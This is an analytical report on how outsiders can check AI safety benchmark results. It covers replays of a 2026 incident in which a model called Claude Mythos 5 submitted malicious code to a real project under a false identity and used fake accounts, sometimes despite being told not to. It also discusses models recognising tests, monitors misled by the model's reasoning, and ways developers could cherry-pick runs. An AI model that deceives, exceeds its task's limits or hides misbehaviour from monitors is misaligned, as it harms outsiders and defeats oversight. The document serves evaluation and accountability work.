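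Even if the scenarios are fixed, a developer can still cheat when an auditor improvises the conversations. The developer could run each scenario three times and keep only the mildest transcript. If the model has an independent 20% chance of misbehaving on each attempt, the reported rate would fall to 0.8%. If it always fails the same 20 scenarios and passes the others, rerunning them would not change the rate. Real models fall somewhere in between, so this method could be more effective than seed shopping.

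For open-weight models, a checker can at least confirm that the recorded text came from the named generator. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to store a compact trace of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token scenario. A checker with the weights can compare this trace with a new calculation, even on different hardware, faster than generating the text again. But the check can't show whether a suite was chosen after 20 others were discarded, because the discarded suites would pass too.

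Sable goes further by fixing the model's random choices. If the lottery supplies the seed, the generator has only one valid output for each prompt, like a template program. An auditor's messages would also be fixed if the target ran the same way, because the conversation so far would determine each reply. Nobody appears to have tried this with a safety benchmark. An enclave containing the generator, auditor, target and judge could achieve much the same result if it ran only once and the public log recorded its start.

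Neither approach would work for Bloom's published scores, which depended on a closed model, Claude Opus 4.1. A FlashProve-style proof could hide the weights, but the prototype doesn't check random sampling. A developer using a closed generator can commit to the transcripts and so prove that it didn't alter them later. Unless an outsider watches the run, readers still have to trust that the developer ran each conversation only once.

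## Cases in which outsiders repeated or disputed a safety finding

Outsiders who did not watch a run can still use its transcript to test what the model would have done under other conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic both did this after a test in July 2026. AISI was measuring how well several models could break into computers when one of them, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Repeating the attempt on the live internet would have been irresponsible, so the two organisations replayed it in simulation and got results that at first seem to conflict.

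### A result that nobody could rerun

In the exercise, each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. UK AISI ran it 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In the most serious run, the model submitted code under a false identity and then used fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

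Critics accepted these facts but questioned the test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the real failure was the lack of monitoring. The task's instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended route into the network, which left the model little chance of succeeding legitimately. But they did not tell it to attack strangers, so this fault is milder than that of a system prompt that practically orders the misbehaviour.

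It was harder to determine whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI could not yet say in August when the model had understood that its actions were real. A clearer briefing might have prevented the attack if the model made an honest mistake, but not if it would have attacked anyway. Rescoring the transcript can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only what the model did with the information it had.

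Both organisations had the original records. They agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI could also read the full written reasoning of every model it tested. It is now sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for a separate review.

### Replaying the attack from different points

In a replay, researchers keep the stored conversation up to a chosen point and let the target continue from there, while another model simulates the websites and tools. They can also edit the stored part to see whether the target behaves differently.

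*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They wrote 16 clarifications that could be added to it, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet was real. For each model, they ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to all 16, for a total of 225 replays of up to 50 turns each.

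Anthropic restarted the conversation from several points, some before the attack began. In some replays, it edited the model's earlier reasoning. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's figures as given in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Researchers | Starting point | Change to the stored conversation | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
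| Anthropic | Early | Its reasoning notes that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | The developers are shown to be real | Stopped in 5% |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | All 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | All 16, plus a section saying not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

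Anthropic's early edit prevented most attacks, but AISI's 16 clarifications prevented none. This could be because AISI intervened after the model had chosen its target and prepared the code. Anthropic's own edits had almost no effect at that stage either. Anthropic suggests that an attack gathers a kind of "momentum".

However, the edits differed in content as well as timing. Anthropic's early edit put a worry about harm into the model's own reasoning, whereas the later edits supplied facts and left the model to draw the conclusion. A model may be more likely to act on a concern that it appears to have raised itself. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding the facts early and the worry late. If the facts alone prevented most attacks when added early enough, timing would be the better explanation.

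Telling Mythos 5 not to attack cut its attacks from 25 in 25 replays to three in 25 (last row of the table), a much larger effect than all the clarifications had. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that it sometimes attacked despite the instruction, which is worrying, but the size of the reduction deserves more attention than it gets. With so few replays, the true attack rate after the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

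None of AISI's replays was an exact rerun, because the researchers replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones in every replay, including those with no clarifications. This makes the model's persistence more striking, but the replays can't show how much those words contributed to the original attack.

Anthropic's figure of 83% can't be compared with the nine runs in 43 that went wrong in the original test. It comes from replays of a conversation that both organisations examined because it had ended in an attack. An outsider who replays only the worst transcript will nearly always find a higher rate of misbehaviour than the developer reported for the whole suite.

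### Did the model deceive itself?

AISI also questioned the model directly in separate copies of the same situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it kept attacking at the same rate. This is good evidence against an honest mistake, since the model could reach the right conclusion from the information it had.

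Support for the broader claim depends on which question the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behavior in only three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Someone who repeated the experiment with the second question could conclude that AISI had exaggerated, even if the models behaved the same way in every replay.

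Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the test's designers because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model, and all of them were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

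This part of the evidence is weaker. A model that correctly says the maintainer is real has no reason to argue for a simulation, so the count partly measures how often each model reached the wrong answer. The one-sidedness is also less surprising than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, and a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A better test would reverse the incentives, so that the model can finish its task only if a person is real but the evidence suggests a simulation. A model engaged in motivated reasoning would then wrongly insist that the person was real, while a model with a general habit of suspecting simulations would conclude that it was in one.

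Another AISI experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers took the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the model got into its task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. This pattern fits both motivated reasoning and Anthropic's idea of momentum. AISI describes its evidence about the cause as relatively indirect, because it lacks details of how Anthropic trained the model.

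### From one transcript to 100 scenarios

A replay can explain a single incident, but it provides little evidence of how widespread the behaviour is. AISI therefore built a new test using Petri. An automated pipeline wrote 100 seed instructions, each describing a different hacking exercise with clear limits on what the model could attack. Every conversation began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the whole environment was simulated. AISI counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

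| Target | Conversations | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
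| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 500 conversations for Mythos 5 are five repetitions of each of the 100 scenarios, so they provide less information than 500 separate scenarios would. The standard error of the 60% is between 2.2 and 4.9 percentage points, depending on how alike the repetitions were. Even with the larger error, Mythos 5 clearly attacked more often than GPT-6 Astra in this test.

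The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack when it encountered or predicted practical obstacles. It might well attack in a scenario with fewer obstacles. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 conversations ran out of room for more text before reaching the turn limit.

GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the new test's 100 scenarios, although they often continued the attack in the replays, where they took over from Mythos 5. The measures differ, since the replays also counted preparations for an attack. The replays could still give a wrong impression of how often these models attack, because the models inherited a half-finished attack and didn't have to think of one themselves. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its own comparisons between models.

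AISI's test is a rebuild, but not an independent one, because the same organisation made the original finding, chose the scenarios and ran the replays. Opus 5 was also the auditor, the judge and one of the targets. The way an auditor model runs a test can change the gaps between targets, so an outsider who wanted to challenge the ranking could start by giving the same 100 seed instructions to an auditor from another company. A different auditor would be unlikely to close the gap between 60% and 1%, but it could easily change the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are one point apart.

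### Better training or better test recognition?

Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often. According to Bot Mutiny, when Anthropic replayed the conversation from early points with newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, none began the attack in more than 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. The two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

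AISI has reason to be cautious. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 suggested that its alignment might be being tested in only 2% of conversations, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. But when asked afterwards, Mythos 5 could identify the purpose of the test in 45% of cases, so a model may suspect a test without saying so. The fall in published attack rates could be due to either training or models recognising the test. As scenarios become more realistic, the fall should shrink if recognition caused it but persist if training did. The most useful next experiment would therefore give old and new models the same tasks in a sealed network of real software, where fewer details would look false.

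UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before its release, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Later analysis showed that in 89% of conversations, the model's reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated. AISI argues that the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and that Mythos 5 made the same kind of statement about people who turned out to be real. These are persuasive reasons not to ignore the result, even if Astra knew that it was harming nobody. They do not establish that Astra would attack in 32% of comparable real tasks, which is why AISI left the model out of its main replay analysis.

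A similar dispute concerns the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic scored 43% of its automated audit transcripts for this model at 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness. A score in that range means that signs inside the model link its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

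The omission matters because differences in test awareness can make one model look safer than another even if both would behave identically in real use. Suppose two models each misbehave in 12% of the conversations they treat as real and in none of those they treat as a test. If test awareness affects 32% of the first model's conversations and 43% of the second's, their measured rates will be 8.2% and 6.8%. Test awareness might not prevent all misbehaviour, though, and could even increase it if a model treats its actions as having no real effects.

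cheema had only the system card, and could use it to show that Anthropic had left a question open, but not to answer that question. Answering it would require either the transcripts with their awareness scores or an experiment that varies how much the scenarios seem like tests while keeping the model the same.

### An incident that a search of the archive missed

A developer's own rescoring can also miss cases. Before AISI's incident became public, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

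Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Recovering the known cases is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how many the search would miss.

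Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because the transcripts were not in the collection it searched, so changing the judge would not have revealed the incident. A checker should ask for a count of every run, including abandoned ones, and compare it with the number of transcripts received.

The target's reasoning can also mislead a judge. Anthropic concluded that one of the monitors it uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made the conduct seem legitimate. Anyone who rescores an archive can guard against this by having the judge score the actions alone, then again with the reasoning included. The conversations where the two verdicts differ are the best ones for a person to read.

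### An order of work for a challenger

If an outsider doubts a developer's report that a model misbehaves in 12% of 100 generated scenarios, and has the item archive, it is usually most efficient to start with the check that takes the least work and change as little as possible at each step.

1. **Rescore the transcripts.** The challenger confirms that none are missing, then reads the 12 flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. If the judge was wrong about half of the flagged cases, the published figure needs correcting before anyone compares new results with it.
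2. **Rerun the stored items.** Running all 100 scenarios again shows whether the same model still produces roughly the same rate. For a single alarming conversation, the challenger should restart from several points, because a replay that begins halfway through an attack may make the model look impossible to stop.
3. **Regenerate the suite.** If the stored items give about 12% again but several new suites average 4%, the original scenarios were unusually good at producing the behaviour. The developer's result is genuine, but it does not describe what the generator normally finds.
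4. **Swap one part at a time.** The challenger can change the judge, the auditor, the instructions or the wording of a question, keeping everything else fixed. In AISI's case, an obvious candidate is the faulty instruction. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs that contained such an error, and rerunning the task in a sealed network with the error corrected would show how much it contributed.
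5. **Rebuild the test.** This takes the most work and can't settle the 12% itself, so it is best saved for a claim that has survived the earlier checks, or for a ranking like the one that Bloom recovered from a system card.

AISI and Anthropic together covered much of this list, but both relied on the same original transcript. Their matching findings that Mythos 5 rarely stopped once it had begun are therefore not independent. If something peculiar to that transcript encourages persistence, it will have affected both sets of replays.

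Challengers can also mislead by running several suites and reporting only the worst result. They should publish their plan before they start and report every suite they run, as they would expect the developer to do.

If the developer is about to retire the target or the auditor, the challenger should instead rerun the stored items first, save everything, and rescore both sets of transcripts later.

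## Who gets access to a secret test, and what they may publish

Most challengers will never get the item archive. If a developer keeps it secret, challengers have to rely on a few trusted outsiders who have seen it, and on what the developer lets those outsiders publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. The agreements cover much more than generated benchmarks, but their terms show how far an outsider could check a figure like the 12%, and how much of that check other people would see.

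### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets.

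Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessment results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

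OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask it to delay publication. Two of the four have published detailed terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

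| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many stored transcripts and some safety documents | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can redact | Certain sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
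| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | No information from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on any request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the investigations but also concludes that the pilot is more restrictive than the pledge.

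The last row of the table matters most for checking a benchmark. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model. If it found, for example, that the model misbehaved in 12% of scenarios, it could not publish that figure, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report. This restriction amounts to a veto over one subject, though Transluce otherwise has editorial control.

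Apollo's rule about staff could also hide selective reporting. Suppose an engineer mentions that the developer generated five suites and reported the one with the lowest failure rate. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the other four suites in the records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but they probably wouldn't know what it was.

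Both evaluators negotiated the right to describe such limits, and Transluce will also list which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. An evaluator that asked for all the transcripts and received only a selection can therefore tell readers, who can give its conclusion less weight.

### What redaction did to one report

METR has already published a report under redaction rules at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began two months before Anthropic announced its arrangement for the six staff, so the terms may differ.

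METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

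METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in scores on the company's capability index gave a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A second team might therefore reach a noticeably different answer by using a different method, but it would need Anthropic's permission to see all the data. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most useful on evidence of that kind.

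METR could still publish its disagreement with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic allowed METR to publish an inconvenient judgment, though they can't fully assess whether that judgment is right.

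### Could a second outsider repeat the work?

A generated benchmark is easier to hand to a second team than an interview-based investigation because its archive is a fixed set of files. Two teams can rescore the same transcripts without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose the published figure is 12% and the first team corrects it to 9%. If the second team also gets 9%, readers have good reason to accept the correction without seeing the transcripts. If it gets 15%, they learn that the result depends heavily on how people interpret the behaviour.

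Transluce could do much of this work with the access it has. Its staff can read stored transcripts and OpenAI's non-public alignment tests, and can run some of their own tests on the available models. They can also read the models' unedited written reasoning, which would help them find cases where a model recognised a test. But another team would need the same permissions from OpenAI to confirm Transluce's findings.

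The four organisations in OpenAI's first phase have mostly different tasks, which covers more areas but leaves most findings with only one outside check. Transluce will review the quality of the alignment tests, and Apollo will look for attempts by models to subvert oversight. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

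Evaluators' internal confidentiality rules also make checking harder. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it prevents most of their colleagues from reviewing the evidence.

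A better approach is the one used for the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, whose transcripts were shared with METR. A developer could likewise agree in advance to give a benchmark archive to two evaluators, and let someone else choose the second.

### Hidden prompts held by a neutral body

An organisation that doesn't sell models can also hold the secret items. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, does this with AILuminate, the safety benchmark that produced the responses Messing analysed. People wrote most of its prompts, so it isn't a generated benchmark, but it addresses the same conflict between secrecy and checking.

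Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Half are practice prompts that developers can use to prepare, and MLCommons has made a sample of 1,200 of these public. MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 prompts hidden and uses them for official grades. A set of judge models marks the responses, and most of the grades depend on how a model's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of reference models. A model gets "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference rate is 10%, a model with a 12% rate is "Good" and one with a 16% rate is "Fair".

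A developer can partly check its official result using the practice prompts. If its model gives unsafe responses to 12% of the hidden official prompts and 11% of the practice prompts, the official result is unsurprising. If the practice rate is only 4%, the developer may have trained on the practice prompts, or the hidden prompts may be harder. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, chance could not explain a gap that large.

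Contesting individual verdicts is much harder, because the developer would have to read the hidden prompts to show that the judges had marked harmless answers as unsafe, and reading them would spoil the test. An independent reviewer could confidentially rescore a random sample using human labels. This review should focus on the judges' errors because sampling error is small. With 12,000 prompts, a 12% rate has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points.

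If MLCommons replaced the hidden prompts, it would have to work out how the new grades compare with the old ones. The reference models make this easier, because harder prompts should also raise their rates of unsafe responses. But the new prompts could still be harder for one model than for another.

### What the transfer of Petri changed

MLCommons controls the prompts, the judges and the official run, while Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, has much less control over Petri's results. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and handed its development to Meridian Labs in May 2026. Anthropic argued that the transfer would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

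Since the transfer, Meridian Labs controls the standard version and decides which seed instructions come with the tool, how the default scoring works and which proposed changes to accept. If Anthropic's next model does badly on a scenario, Anthropic can no longer remove that scenario from the standard set. Outsiders could have noticed such a removal, since the code is open. A neutral owner matters more for decisions that leave little trace, such as turning down a useful scenario suggested by one of Anthropic's competitors.

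Even under neutral ownership, whoever runs Petri chooses the auditor, the judge and the seed instructions, and decides whether to publish the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and can continue to do so with its own models as auditor and judge. One model can also still be auditor, judge and target at once, as Claude Opus 5 was in UK AISI's hacking scenarios.

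Some changes in Petri 3.0, which Anthropic announced with the transfer, affect how easily others can repeat a result. Users can now change the auditor or the target without changing the other. An add-on called Dish can run a test with a product's real system prompt and the real software around the model, which should make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. But if a company keeps its system prompt or software private, only the company and people it trusts can run the most realistic version.

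Meridian Labs could make testing more neutral by publishing a standard configuration that specifies a dated set of seed instructions, an auditor, several judges from different companies and a minimum number of runs. A developer could still use other settings, but readers would know that it had departed from the standard and could ask why.

### What standards and laws require

The rules on outside checks range from voluntary standards to binding law. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI. NIST AI 800-2 is guidance on automated benchmarks from the US standards institute, which first issued it as a draft in January 2026. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models. California has a frontier AI law, SB 53.

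| Document | Relevant requirement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's access, independence and transparency | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Share details of how the evaluation was run, report uncertainty and qualify claims | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and document adversarial testing | Binding on providers of models with systemic risk |
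| EU code of practice | Make evaluations reproducible, supply samples to the regulator and, with exceptions, use independent outside evaluators | Voluntary to sign, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Binding on large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

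The EU code is the most specific about transcripts. For each relevant evaluation, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. Five is very few for a generated suite. If ten of the 100 scenarios have loaded system prompts, five random transcripts have only about a 42% chance of including at least one, and they will contain, on average, fewer than one of the 12 flagged conversations. The office's right to ask for more samples is therefore more valuable than the five-sample minimum.

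The code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Signatories can support a reproducibility claim by giving the AI Office the materials in confidence, so the public may never see them. Signatories must also describe how they ran and scored each evaluation and how the scores compare across model versions. But the code doesn't set a minimum number of repeat runs, so a provider could use a single suite to meet the requirement to supply samples.

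The code also lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code largely leaves open what counts as adequate access in practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

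SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes, but the developer must describe the nature of the redactions and the reason for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retained information would help a later investigator but not an outsider who wants to rescore a benchmark now, since the law requires developers to publish summaries of assessments, not transcripts.

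None of these documents gives a member of the public the right to rerun a company's secret test. The agreements with METR, Transluce and Apollo go further than the law in some respects, but they depend on the companies' consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that assessors lack common technical standards and so design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare.

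### The case for confidential checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone isn't enough, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that would remain reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. Anthropic similarly argues for giving evaluators access that the public doesn't have, because some information could help malicious users or reveal how the company trains its models.

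Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. An outsider who regenerates a public benchmark after release can't learn what an earlier version of the model did inside the company, or whether the company trained the model on similar scenarios, which would help explain a suspiciously good score.

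These arguments work only if readers can trust the insiders. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says they can't. Gyges thinks that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, on the grounds that METR has none of a government regulator's power.

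METR's later disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which came after Gyges wrote, is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. Payment is a further concern, and evaluators differ in whether they accept it. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts model access and free usage from companies. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. Anthropic does pay Accenture, but Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

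### The case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders should see as much of the evidence as possible. Her main argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator who simply certifies a company's claims is therefore asking readers to trust a scientific judgment that other experts might not share.

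Published evidence would let other companies copy methods that work and let scientists without a stake in the industry join the debate. It would also let readers tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. In EconoTimes' report, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

Cotra accepts that companies will redact intellectual property and that readers will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should not also have to trust the evaluators' interpretation. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face tried to meet this standard, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as the people who wrote it. But METR did not publish its prompts or code. If those prompts told a model how to classify transcripts, readers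 could debate what the resulting counts mean but couldn't check whether they were correct. The choice of judge changed failure rates substantially in the SSP-Bench experiments, so the accuracy of those counts is a large part of the result to take on trust.

Supporters of confidential checking can reply that full publication would sometimes reveal commercial secrets or dangerous answers, and might spoil the test. That reply is much stronger for METR's report, which relied on internal data about computing power and staffing that competitors could use, than for a Bloom suite, which consists mainly of invented conversations and scores. Publishing the judge's instructions reveals very little about how a company trains its models and doesn't reveal the test scenarios.

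A developer could therefore let vetted evaluators examine the training data and the live archive, while publishing the scoring rule, the judge's instructions and the result of every run. Once it replaces the suite, it could also publish most of the archive. If the developer still wants to redact something, the evaluators should say which of their conclusions depend on the redacted material, as METR did, so that readers know which ones they are taking on trust.
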